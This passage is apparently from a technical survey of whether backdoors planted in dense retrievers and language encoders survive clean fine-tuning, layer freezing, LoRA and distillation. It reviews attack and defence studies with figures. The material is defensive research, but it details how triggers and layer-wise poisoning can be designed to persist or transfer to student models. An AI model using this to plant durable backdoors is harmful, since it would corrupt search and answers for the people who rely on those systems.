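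A correction can also stop too early, because the loss compares the right page only with the other candidates in the batch. Suppose a triggered query has a similarity of 0.40 with the right page, 0.30 with each of 127 wrong pages in the batch, and 0.80 with the attacker's page, which isn't in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01, the right page gets 99.4% of the softmax weight and the loss is 0.006. The pair then contributes almost nothing to training, although the attacker's page would still rank first in a real search. If the attacker's page were in the batch, the loss would be about 40.

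The same limit applies to untargeted backdoors. A batch of 256 queries with 16 passages each contains at most 4,096 candidates. A passage that outranks 4,095 randomly chosen others could still rank below about 5,000 passages in a collection of 21 million, and Xu and colleagues' agent receives only the top three. Harder negatives would make the test stricter.

### How hard negatives strengthen an attack during planting

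Long and colleagues found that hard negatives can help an attacker. They trained DPR on WebQuestions, which has about 2,400 training questions, and put grammatical errors in 20% of the pairs. The attacker's 10,000 ungrammatical passages made up 0.048% of the collection, and an attack succeeded if at least one of them ranked in the top *k*. The study appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025 as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*, but the figures below are from its 2024 version.

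| Negatives for each query | Top 5, query with errors (%) | Top 50, query with errors (%) | Top 50, clean query (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 127 in-batch | 3.45 | 14.71 | 1.67 |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 8.42 | 25.69 | 7.04 |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 10.33 | 32.92 | 3.94 |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 12.50 | 35.29 | 3.74 |
| 63 in-batch, poisoned ones removed, 64 hard | 50.10 | 72.69 | 21.95 |
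| 128 hard | 59.94 | 82.73 | 40.85 |

A random draw of 50 passages from the collection would include one of the attacker's about 2.4% of the time, and a clean DPR given clean queries returned one 1.97% of the time. The missing control is a clean DPR given queries with errors. In a separate test with Contriever, a clean retriever returned an attacker's passage in the top 25 for 8.9% of such queries, and a backdoored one did so for 35.5%. Some of the success in the table is therefore probably not due to the backdoor, but query errors alone can't explain a rise from 15% to 83%.

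Long and colleagues explain this by which wrong passages contain grammatical errors. With 127 in-batch negatives and 20% of pairs poisoned, a query has about 25 ungrammatical wrong passages among its candidates. Hard negatives retrieved with BM25 come mostly from clean text. If the right passage is the only ungrammatical candidate, the model can easily find it by matching errors in the query with errors in the passage. If other candidates are also ungrammatical, this shortcut matches the query to them too, and the loss pushes the query away from them. When the researchers tested this by removing the poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives in the smaller mixed setting, top-50 success rose from 32.92% to 72.69%.

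The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Assume that errors add the same component $c$ to the embedding of every ungrammatical passage, in a direction that grammatical passages don't use. For a poisoned query, the pull in that direction is

$$
\frac{c}{\tau}\,(1 - P_{\text{err}})
$$

where $P_{\text{err}}$ is the total weight of all ungrammatical candidates, including the right one. Let the right passage hold half the weight. If every wrong passage is grammatical, the bracket is 0.5. If ungrammatical wrong passages hold another 0.4, it is only 0.1. As the encoder learns the shortcut, those passages gain more weight and the pull shrinks further.

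Removing the poisoned negatives had a much smaller effect without hard negatives, raising attack success only from 14.71% to 25.69%. Random wrong passages are usually about something else, so the encoder can reject them by topic and has little need for the errors. Hard negatives share the topic, so the errors are more useful for rejecting them.

The results for clean queries fit this account. When training used only hard negatives, 40.85% of clean queries retrieved an attacker's passage in the top 50. That training rarely used ungrammatical passages as negatives, so it did little to push them away from any query. The attack was strongest in this setting but also easiest to notice.

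### Hard negatives during clean fine-tuning

Long and colleagues measured planting, not survival, so what follows is inference from their mechanism and the gradient.

In the experiment that reached 82.73%, hard negatives strengthened the attack because the trigger helped to separate right passages from wrong ones. A trigger that is missing from the clean data can't help with this, so the ranking in the table shouldn't carry over when a team fine-tunes a backdoored retriever with hard negatives.

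Grammatical errors are an exception because they also occur in clean data. The documentation team's customers make mistakes in their tickets, while its manual pages have presumably been edited. Clean training would pair ungrammatical queries with grammatical pages, which should weaken an association between errors in queries and errors in pages. If the team instead trained on forum questions and replies, both sides of a correct pair would often contain errors, and hard negatives taken from edited pages might reinforce the backdoor.

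If the trigger is truly absent, hard negatives should mainly affect drift. They keep $1-p^+$ high for many pairs where easy negatives would leave it near zero, so more tickets continue to move the shared weights and a backdoor should fade somewhat faster. But the difference $d^+ - d_j$ is small when two pages are nearly alike, so each correction may adjust fine details and leave the trigger's region of the embedding space mostly in place.

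Teams often find hard negatives by running their training queries through the retriever itself. If the retriever is backdoored but the tickets don't contain the trigger, it ranks pages normally and should rarely return the attacker's page. After Xu and colleagues planted their targeted backdoor, the Pavia passage appeared in searches for 1.8 to 2.7% of clean questions, compared with none before. At a rate of 2%, a team with 5,000 tickets would find the attacker's page among the top results for about 100 of them and could use it as a hard negative. Training would push the page away from those tickets, but this would damage the backdoor only if the tickets' embeddings were close to those of triggered queries.

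If some tickets do contain the trigger, the backdoored retriever returns the attacker's page for exactly those tickets. The page then joins the candidates with nearly all the weight, and the gradient becomes approximately

$$
-\frac{1}{\tau}\,(d^+ - d_{\text{attacker}})
$$

Using the attacker's page as a hard negative pulls the query directly away from that page and towards the right one until the right page ranks higher. BM25 would be unlikely to pick a passage about a cathedral as a hard negative for a question about a pump valve, because the two share few words. For a common trigger, the compromised encoder could therefore be a better source of hard negatives than BM25.

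An untargeted backdoor would take more work to correct this way. When one set of irrelevant pages drops out of the top results, other irrelevant pages can replace it, so the team would have to search for new hard negatives repeatedly during training. The team also can't use passages as negatives if the attacker adds them only after training, as Long and colleagues' attack allows.

Some training methods would also push an unrelated page away less strongly. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) gives each negative its own temperature, with a lower temperature and so a larger penalty for those that probably come from the same domain as the query. Training with such a method would mainly separate similar manual pages. An attacker's page about an unrelated subject would get a higher temperature and a weaker push, even when it was among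 the candidates.

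## Which layers hold the backdoor

A team that adapts a downloaded encoder can freeze some layers, train only small add-on matrices, or reset part of the network. Each choice leaves a different set of the attacker's weights unchanged, so whether the backdoor survives can depend on which layers hold it.

The base version of BERT has an embedding table, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, followed by 12 layers that combine information from different tokens. The backdoor could be in the trigger's own vector, which fine-tuning on clean data barely changes. It could also be in the early layers, where it would be protected if fine-tuning mostly changes the later ones, or in the late layers, which produce the final vector used to compare texts in search. There is evidence for all three, mainly because a backdoor ends up in whichever weights the attacker trained.

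### A backdoor in one word's vector

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, planted a backdoor by changing one row of the embedding table. They inserted a rare token such as "cf" into sentences and adjusted only that token's vector until a BERT classifier gave the attacker's label. They kept the vector at its original length, which makes the change harder to spot. The attack changes 768 of about 110 million weights, and the model handles text without the token exactly as before.

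They then fine-tuned the tampered models on clean reviews for three epochs. The table shows how often triggered reviews got the attacker's label. Plain poisoning trains all the weights, and RIPPLES is the improved attack by Kurita and colleagues.

| Attacker's data | Victim's data | Plain poisoning (%) | RIPPLES (%) | One vector (%) | Clean model (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.2 |
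| IMDb | SST-2 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 7.2 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 8.7 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 34.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 8.7 |

The one-vector attack survived in every case, and changing the dataset weakened it by half a point at most. Plain poisoning did badly only when the attacker used SST-2 and the victim used IMDb. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because a backdoor's effect shrinks as the text gets longer. SST-2's training texts average 10 words, while IMDb's reviews average about 230.

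Their tests without further fine-tuning support this. A vector learned from SST-2 worked on only 73% of Amazon reviews, which average 78 words, while a vector learned from 300-word samples of Wikipedia text worked on 99.9%. An attacker can therefore compensate by training on long texts.

But length doesn't fully explain the 34.6%. When the researchers used SST-2 to poison a finished IMDb classifier and tested it without further training, plain poisoning succeeded on 98.6% of IMDb reviews. The two models had different starting points, but the contrast suggests that clean fine-tuning caused much of the drop in success.

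The one-vector attack also depends on the layers above, which have to turn the unusual vector into a strong signal. Fine-tuning changes those layers even if it doesn't change the vector. Yang and colleagues trained their clean classifiers for these two datasets at low learning rates (0.00001 and 0.00002), and the later fine-tuning was probably just as gentle. Under harsher fine-tuning, Kurita and colleagues' replacement vector usually failed without the gradient penalty, although that vector may have been weaker even before fine-tuning.

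A similar attack on search would need a single vector that moves any query closer to the attacker's page in an otherwise clean retriever. Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers, which require less precision.

### A backdoor in the early layers

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary poisoning puts the backdoor in layers where later fine-tuning can overwrite it. The attacker usually computes the loss from the last layer's output, so the poisoning mostly changes the late layers, which are also the ones that fine-tuning changes most.

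Their alternative applies the loss at every layer. Let $h_i$ be the first token's vector after layer $i$ for a clean text, $h_i^*$ the same vector for a triggered text, and $F$ a classifier that all the layers share. The attacker minimises

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{12} \Big[ L_P\big(F(h_i^*),\, y_{\text{attacker}}\big) + L_{FT}\big(F(h_i),\, y_{\text{correct}}\big) \Big]
$$

Each layer then has to detect the trigger well enough to produce the attacker's label by itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean reviews at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate they had used for poisoning. The "penalty" column shows RIPPLES without its replacement vector, a weaker baseline than the full method.

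| Attacker's data | Victim's data | Plain poisoning (%) | Penalty (%) | Every layer (%) | Clean model (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 8.9 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 8.9 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 8.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 8.6 |

In the first row, poisoning every layer kept the rate 48 points above the clean model's, compared with 3 points for plain poisoning. At a learning rate of 0.00002 all the methods worked, so the advantage appears only under harsher training. On spam, at a learning rate of 0.00005, the advantage ranged from 35 points (79% against 44%) to none (81% against 82%), depending on the datasets.

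The last row of the table again combines short poisoning texts with long reviews, and even the layer-wise attack almost failed there. These tests used one trigger per review, while Yang and colleagues used one per 100 words. With ten triggers per review, the success rate rose from 15% to 56% for the layer-wise attack and from 11% to 37% for plain poisoning. So some of the apparent forgetting is dilution of the trigger in a long text. Search queries are usually short, so dilution should matter less for a trigger placed in a query.

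To find out where the backdoor had survived, Li and colleagues took a prediction from each layer of a fine-tuned model. Triggered text still produced the attacker's label in the lower layers, and the effect weakened only in the top few. They also measured how far the trigger moved the first token's vector compared with a harmless rare token. In the model poisoned with the penalty method, the trigger had little effect in the lower layers, but in the layer-wise model the difference appeared from the first layers on.

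They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. That is plausible, but these tests measured the layers' outputs. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would be more direct. Their results also show a limit of the early-layer strategy, since a signal can survive in the lower layers and still fade before it reaches the final vector, the only one a retriever uses.

Li and colleagues also tried a trigger made of two tokens, such as "cf bb", and trained the model to ignore either token alone. After fine-tuning on reviews, the two-token trigger did nearly as well as a single token. On the spam dataset Enron it did better, at 72% against 48% for the single token. Each row of the embedding table represents one token regardless of its neighbours, so the table can't hold this kind of backdoor by itself, and some layer above it has to detect the combination.

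### Swapping the parts of a backdoored encoder

Chen and colleagues tested more directly where BadCSE, their contrastive backdoor in sentence embeddings, is located. They built two hybrids from a clean model and a backdoored one. The first combined the backdoored embedding table with the clean body (all the layers above the table), and the second combined the clean table with the backdoored body. They then ran 200 sentences through all four models, with and without a trigger.

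On triggered sentences, the hybrid with the backdoored table behaved like the clean model, and the one with the backdoored body behaved like the fully backdoored model. The backdoor was therefore in the body, and replacing the table wouldn't remove it. The researchers judged this from a t-SNE plot, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and can distort distances. The two clusters were clearly separate, but the plot can't show whether the table made a small contribution. The test also treats the body as a whole, so it can't distinguish early layers from late ones.

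Chen and colleagues measured the attention from the first token to the trigger, "cf", in each layer. It was strong in the last four of the backdoored model's 12 layers, but not in any layer of the clean model. This fits a backdoor in the late layers, but the result comes from one sentence, "I love the cf music". High attention also doesn't prove that those layers are responsible, because earlier layers may have changed the vector for "cf" in a way that made later ones attend to it.

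The swap and the one-vector attack seem to conflict because the two attacks trained different weights. Yang and colleagues froze everything except the trigger's vector, so the backdoor could only go there. They also used a learning rate of 0.05, 2,500 times the 0.00002 typical of BERT fine-tuning, so the vector could change completely within a few steps. BadCSE trained the whole encoder. At ordinary learning rates, a single vector can't move far, but small changes to millions of weights in the body can add up to a large effect.

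CareAttack, which edits the feed-forward parts of three late layers in a retriever, likewise shows that late layers can hold a planted association, but not that other attackers' backdoors would end up there. A team that downloads an encoder from a stranger doesn't know which weights an attacker may have trained.

### How retrieval training changes an encoder's internals

The early-layer strategy assumes that later training mostly changes the top layers. Li and colleagues inferred this from classifiers, and contrastive training might behave differently. In *Dense Passage Retrieval: Is it Retrieving?*, Reichman and Heck (2024) compared BERT with the retriever DPR and concluded that retrieval training changes how the model accesses its stored knowledge but not the knowledge itself. If so, a planted association might also survive.

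Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025) repeated the comparison on more models in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the final embedding and counted the neurons that contributed at least a tenth as much as the strongest one. DPR's training raised the count by 32 to 41% in what they call the intermediate layers. "Intermediate" refers to the first of the two feed-forward steps in each of BERT's 12 layers, not to the middle layers of the network.

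The increase didn't extend to other retrievers. Contriever, which uses mean pooling, had fewer active neurons than BERT, and RepLlama, which is built on a large generative model, had fewer than its own base model. DPR's two encoders also differed from each other. In the second step of the feed-forward parts, the question encoder had fewer active neurons in the early layers, while the passage encoder had more in the late layers. A backdoor that starts out identical in both encoders may therefore change differently in each.

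Yao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer's embeddings to pick the relevant passage from a small set. DPR did no better than untrained BERT. RepLlama improved on its base model by 18 to 22% in the deeper layers, with the large gains starting after layer 12, which is consistent with retrieval training mostly changing the upper layers. But the test is weak evidence of retrieval ability, because the classifier could only add up the query and passage coordinates, and matching a query to a passage requires multiplying them.

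None of these measurements shows how far the weights moved, and none involved a trigger. Yao and colleagues also warn that their method of counting neurons may not be reliable for dense retrieval. The safest conclusion is that retrieval training doesn't change all encoders the same way, so a rule about which layers an attacker can safely use in BERT classifiers may not hold for another model or pooling method.

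### Directions instead of layers

Two studies from 2026 describe a backdoor's location by directions within the weights. A layer multiplies an incoming vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose triggered text gives $x$ a component along some direction $v$, and ordinary text gives it almost none. The backdoor can then consist of what $W$ does to $v$, even if that behaviour is spread thinly over thousands of weights.

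This helps explain why clean training can miss it in any layer. For clean inputs $x_i$, with $g_i$ the gradient at the layer's output, one step of plain gradient descent changes the layer's response to $v$ by

$$
\Delta W\, v = -\eta \sum_i g_i \,(x_i \cdot v)
$$

If no clean input has a component along $v$, every term is zero. The same effect protects the vector of an absent token, but here it applies to the whole network. Adam weakens this protection because it rescales each weight's update separately. Changes in lower layers can also alter the direction of the triggered text's representation.

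*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports results that fit this account in models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, clean fine-tuning of the model LLaVA left the success rate above 83% for five of six attacks. With another model, clean fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the score on ordinary inputs fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Finding the directions that the backdoor had taken over and removing them from the weights cut every attack's success rate to 0%, usually without harming ordinary performance. The method needed only 64 clean examples and eight training steps to build a stand-in for an unpoisoned model.

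*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a related repair for text triggers. The researchers scanned the change in a model's weights for tokens that stood out, then used the recovered token to build a rank-one edit, which changes a matrix's response to a single direction. The edit removed the backdoor, while every alternative they tried failed. The scan worked best when they compared the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the backdoor. With only the original base model for comparison, one of the trigger's tokens still ranked first, third and fifth in the vocabulary in three runs.

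Neither result shows that the methods work on a retriever. If they do work on one, how many layers a team trains would matter less than whether the training changes the right direction, and a very small edit could remove a backdoor that long training on clean data leaves in place.

### Partial and full fine-tuning

The documentation team can still choose which weights to train. The table compares its options with the two experiments described earlier that trained compromised retrievers on clean data, one by Xu and colleagues and the other in the CareAttack study.

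| What the team trains | What it keeps from the attacker | Tested in either retriever study? |
|---|---|---|
| A new layer on a frozen encoder | The whole encoder | No |
| Everything except the embedding table | All token vectors | No |
| Top layers only | Token vectors and lower layers | Only in a 20-step stage run by the attacker |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | The original weights, plus a trained correction | Yes, in the attention layers |
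| All weights | Only what training happens not to change | Yes |
| All weights, after resetting the upper layers | The lower layers as a starting point | No |
| All weights, with a new pooling method | The whole encoder as a starting point | No |

A frozen encoder gives the backdoor the most protection, because triggered queries keep exactly the same embedding. Suppose the team multiplies every embedding by a trained matrix $M$. If a triggered query's embedding is $q^*$ and the attacker's page has the embedding $d$, the distance between them afterward satisfies

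$$
\lVert Mq^* - Md \rVert \le \lVert M \rVert \, \lVert q^* - d \rVert
$$

where $\lVert M \rVert$ is the most that $M$ can stretch any vector. Two embeddings that almost coincide will normally stay close. But if the team applies $M$ only to queries, to avoid embedding its whole collection again, the query moves while the page stays put, and the attack may fail.

Freezing only the embedding table should make little difference to a rare trigger, whose vector hardly changes during fine-tuning. It could help a backdoor survive if the trigger is a common word such as "author", since the clean data could no longer adjust that word's vector. If the encoder is a lightly modified BERT, the team could instead replace the table with the one from the official version. That would remove a backdoor planted only in one token's vector, but the BadCSE swap shows that it wouldn't remove one in the encoder's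 body. The pruning defence that Xu and colleagues tested left the embedding table untouched, so it wouldn't remove a backdoor planted only there.

Training only the top layers leaves any early-layer signal in place. The upper layers could learn to ignore that signal, but clean data without the trigger doesn't train them to. If the backdoor depends on late attention, as BadCSE's may, training the top layers would at least change the relevant weights. In the closest evidence from a retriever, Xu and colleagues' short corrective stage on the last two layers barely reduced the attack's success rate. But that stage could change a weight by only about 0.00016, so the result doesn't show what longer training would do.

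LoRA adds a low-rank correction $BA$ to a frozen matrix $W$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the team trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. A correction of this size could still be large enough to remove a backdoor, since the rank-one edit described above is even smaller, but clean training provides no information about the trigger.

LoRA might disturb an unseen direction that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged. $A$ normally starts with random values, so $Av$ isn't zero. As $B$ learns from clean data, the correction $BAv$ also changes the response to the trigger. This change is essentially random and may be too small to matter. The CareAttack study doesn't test this, because its adapters weren't applied to the weights that the attack had edited.

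Fine-tuning on clean data has the most ways to disturb a backdoor when it updates all the weights. Xu and colleagues mention no frozen layers in their clean fine-tuning, so they apparently updated all the weights, and their backdoor survived 30 epochs. They didn't repeat the run with some layers frozen, and the CareAttack study used a different retriever, attack and dataset, so comparing the two studies can't show whether full fine-tuning weakens a backdoor more than LoRA does.

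Resetting the upper layers to random values before training would erase anything stored there, including an attack like CareAttack if the reset covered the edited layers. A backdoor in the lower layers could still produce a distinctive signal, but the new upper layers would not have been trained to turn it into the attacker's chosen embedding. A targeted backdoor would therefore probably fail, while an untargeted one might survive because the new layers wouldn't process the unusual input properly. Resetting a finished retriever would also remove whatever search ability those layers held, and the team's few thousand tickets might not be enough to restore it.

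Changing the pooling method can weaken a backdoor before fine-tuning begins. If the attack changes only the first token's final vector, switching to mean pooling reduces that vector's weight to one twentieth in the embedding of a 20-token query. The attack stays stronger if the trigger also changes the other tokens' vectors. Shen, Ji and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare triggers for both pooling methods in advance.

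## What distillation passes on

The documentation team could also use distillation, in which a backdoored encoder can be either the student or the teacher. If the team fine-tunes the downloaded encoder to imitate a clean cross-encoder, the downloaded encoder is the student, and training starts from the attacker's weights. If the team finds the downloaded encoder too slow and trains a small new encoder to copy it, the downloaded encoder is the teacher, and the new one can acquire the backdoor only through the teacher's outputs. A claim that distillation removes or spreads backdoors is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which model had the backdoor.

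### The usual objectives

Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the student's scores for a right and a wrong document, and $t^+$ and $t^-$ the teacher's. Score-margin regression, or MarginMSE, minimises

$$
\big[(s^+ - s^-) - (t^+ - t^-)\big]^2
$$

Margin regression trains the student to match the size of the teacher's margin as well as its sign, which could help with a triggered ticket in the training data. In the earlier example, the contrastive loss had almost stopped correcting such a ticket because the right page led the other pages in the batch by 0.10, although the attacker's page would still rank first in a real search. If a clean teacher's margin is 0.40, the student's margin of 0.10 is 0.30 too small, so margin regression keeps pulling the ticket towards the right page.

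The Kullback–Leibler (KL) objective, part of E5's second training stage, minimises $\sum_j r_j \log(r_j/p_j)$, where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give candidate $j$. For a query embedding $q$ and candidate embeddings $d_j$, the gradient is

$$
\nabla_q L = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j (p_j - r_j)\, d_j
$$

The contrastive gradient is the special case in which $r_j$ is 1 for the right document and 0 for the others. If the student gives the right document a probability of 0.88, that probability is 0.12 below the contrastive target but only 0.02 below the target set by a teacher that gives the document 0.90.

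Embedding matching minimises $1 - \cos(f_S(x), f_T(x))$, where $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ are the student's and the teacher's embeddings of a text $x$. The teacher must produce embeddings, which rules out a cross-encoder. MarginMSE and the KL objective constrain only a query's scores against the listed candidates, whereas embedding matching trains the student to reproduce the teacher's embedding of the query itself. A clean teacher would therefore move a triggered training query away from the attacker's page even if that page never appeared in training. A backdoored teacher would pass on the attacker's embedding just as precisely.

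Some objectives also change the scale of the scores. Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers*, analysed PairMSE, which compares every pair of candidates for a query. Up to a factor of two, it equals

$$
(\sigma_S - \sigma_T)^2 + 2\,\sigma_S\,\sigma_T\,(1-\rho)
$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of the student's and teacher's scores for those candidates, and $\rho$ is their correlation. When the teacher's scores were nearly tied, training mostly compressed the student's scores, to 0.34 of their original spread in one model.

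The study didn't involve backdoors, but if scores for triggered queries shrank by the same factor, an attacker's margin of 0.25 would fall to 0.085 without any change in the ranking. Raw similarities must therefore be corrected for scale before they can give early warning that a backdoor is fading.

### A backdoored student with a clean teacher

A clean teacher knows the right answer to a triggered query, but it can pass that on only if triggered queries are in the training set. If the tickets never contain "cf", the teacher's scores carry no information about it, and the student's response to "cf" changes only through drift in the shared weights, as in contrastive training. There may even be less drift, because the KL gradient shrinks as the student comes to agree with its teacher. (Adam's rescaling would offset part of that.)

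On some training sets, the two methods give nearly the same results. Dubovikov and colleagues used a large embedding model to find hard negatives for each labelled document. With those negatives, a small student learned as much from the label alone as from the teacher's scores. Distillation runs can also be short: one of their students trained for only 557 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The longest clean run on the "author" backdoor used about six times as many steps and twice the learning rate. They also trained only low-rank adapters, so the training would have done little to remove a planted trigger.

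The closest experiment on a backdoored student used image encoders. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) planted BadEncoder's backdoor in an encoder, then fine-tuned a copy of it on clean images to make a teacher. They distilled the teacher into three kinds of student, using 5% of the original training data. The table shows attack success rates for classifiers built on each encoder.

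| Task | Poisoned encoder (%) | Teacher (%) | Student starting from poisoned weights (%) | Student starting from random weights (%) | Student first trained on clean images (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic signs | 98.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| House numbers | 99.1 | 37.1 | 51.7 | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| Objects | 99.7 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 99.2 | 21.6 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.3 |

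Distillation on clean images removed most of the backdoor from the poisoned student, but the backdoor was still stronger in that student than in its teacher on every task. It also averaged 10 points higher than in the student that started from random weights, so some of the attacker's association apparently remained in the weights. For a second attack, which poisoned the encoder's training data, the starting weights made almost no difference (9.3% for the poisoned student, 8.9% for the one first trained on clean images).

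These figures have no clean encoder as a control, and the house-number rates are high for every student, so some of the measured effect may be ordinary misclassification. The poisoned student also lost about six points of accuracy. The objective compared the two networks at every layer, which constrains the student far more than matching only a retriever's final scores would. With a cross-encoder as teacher, the attacker's weights could probably stay closer to their original values.

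A student model can acquire a backdoor even when both it and its teacher start clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) poisoned only the data. They altered images until a clean teacher misclassified them as the attacker's class, then added a small white square. The student learned to link the square to that class, although the teacher did not respond to the square on ordinary images. They report that the attack still worked when they poisoned 10% of the images in the class they drew them from, which in CIFAR-10, one of their datasets, is 500 of 50,000 images.

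Search training data might be easier to poison this way. Long and colleagues' ungrammatical pairs were correct matches, so a clean cross-encoder would presumably score them highly without further manipulation.

### A backdoored teacher with a fresh student

The best evidence on distilling a backdoored teacher comes from generative language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2, which gave harmful answers when a trigger appeared, into clean Llama 2 models. They trained each student on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, to match the teacher's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token. The triggers worked 10 to 93% of the time on the teachers but at most 5.7% of the time on the students, and never more than 3 percentage points above the rate without a trigger.

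De Muri and colleagues blame the choice of triggers. Attackers usually pick rare tokens to avoid activating a backdoor by accident, and those tokens were rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions. The researchers therefore built triggers from several words that are each common in data likely to be used for distillation but seldom occur together. The full trigger almost never appears while the student trains, but each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's scores towards the planted behaviour, and the student learns those shifts.

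The next table gives results for three pairs of models, all distilled on Alpaca. The two planted behaviours were giving harmful answers and replying in French.

| Teacher and student | Planted behaviour | Student with trigger (%) | Student without trigger (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, Llama 2 | Harmful answers | 25.3 | 5.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2, Mistral | Harmful answers | 20.7 | 21.1 | −0.4 |
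| Qwen2.5, smaller Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers | 63.3 | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2, Llama 2 | French replies | 62.8 | 1.9 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2, Mistral | French replies | 68.6 | 3.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, smaller Qwen2.5 | French replies | 49.7 | 1.7 | 48.0 |

The French backdoor clearly passed to all three students. The harmful-answer backdoor did not pass to Mistral. That student became less safe in general, and the trigger had no further effect. The 63.3% for Qwen2.5 also mostly reflects a loss of safety that appears without the trigger.

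Attackers also did better when they guessed the distillation data correctly. With triggers chosen for Alpaca alone, the harmful-answer attack succeeded on 23.9% of requests after distillation on Alpaca, but on only 7.8% after distillation on a collection of real conversations. Choosing the trigger words from three datasets raised the success rate to 59.9% for the real conversations but lowered it to 16.9% for Alpaca. De Muri and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger's words and then gradually putting them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more examples.

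*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of the teacher's output also affects whether a backdoor passes to the student. The teachers refused ordinary requests when a trigger appeared. Students trained on text the teacher wrote refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, no more than untouched models, while students trained to match its logits on ordinary questions refused 31%.

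The overlap between the trigger and the distillation data had a large effect on the logit-trained students. For Gemma-4B, a trigger of three common words caused refusals 85.5% of the time after distillation on ordinary questions, but 2.0% of the time after distillation on number sequences. For a five-digit trigger, the figures were 44% and 35%.

Even the made-up word "BadMagic" reached 41.5% in that model, which conflicts with the near-total failure of rare triggers elsewhere. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) also distilled logits from teachers with a rare refusal trigger. When no training prompt contained the trigger, their students responded to it no more than to other meaningless strings. But they counted only refusals in the exact planted words. Mansurov and colleagues found that their own students almost always paraphrased the refusal, and all scored 0%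 by exact match. Sumit and colleagues may have missed a weaker form of inheritance, though their students were also smaller than their teachers and had less training.

They also show why such tests need a student trained without a teacher for comparison. When 150 of 3,000 training prompts contained the trigger at the end, a Llama student learned the backdoor from its teacher almost perfectly. Another Llama student, trained without a teacher on the same prompts with human-written answers and the planted refusals, learned it nearly as well, so the poisoned examples were enough by themselves. A smaller Qwen student needed the teacher. The data also affected where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers responded to it in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end, but their students responded mainly at the end, where it had appeared in training.

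### Image backdoors that pass through

Image studies have found much higher transfer rates. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) used the variance of an image's pixel brightness as the trigger. An image activates the backdoor when its variance passes a threshold, as some clean images naturally do, so the distillation data include triggered examples even though the attacker did not alter that data. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time after distillation, compared with an average of 1.4% for earlier attacks with artificial triggers.

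Text has similar properties, such as length, formality and grammatical errors. If grammatical errors in a query trigger the teacher's backdoor, tickets from the documentation team's customers will include triggered examples.

A backdoor can pass to a student even when its trigger never appears in the distillation data. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned a teacher at a very low learning rate to plant a backdoor triggered by a barely visible pattern. They then distilled the teacher on separate clean images into students with three architectures, using three distillation methods. On CIFAR-10, the pattern fooled clean students 3 to 5% of the time. It fooled students of the backdoored teacher 89 to nearly 100% of the time in eight of the nine combinations of architecture and method, and 61% of the time in the other. Wang and Zhao suggest that such gentle fine-tuning ties the backdoor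 to features the teacher uses on ordinary images, so the teacher's outputs on clean images contain a trace of the backdoor.

The same study found a serious flaw in the evidence for an earlier attack, ADBA. On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger fooled clean models 85 to 97% of the time, so its 90 to 97% success rate in distilled students is almost no evidence that they inherited the backdoor. Without the test on clean models, this flaw would have gone unnoticed. On a larger image dataset, the trigger fooled clean models only about 1% of the time, so the problem did not occur on every dataset.

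Copying a teacher's internal features or embeddings can also spread a backdoor. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distilled a poisoned image classifier's features into a new model, which inherited the backdoor. They had noticed that features vary more in backdoored models than in clean ones, so their defence, RobustKD, penalises that variance during distillation. They report that it cut attack success by 85% on average. This work doesn't show whether backdoored text encoders also have unusually variable features.

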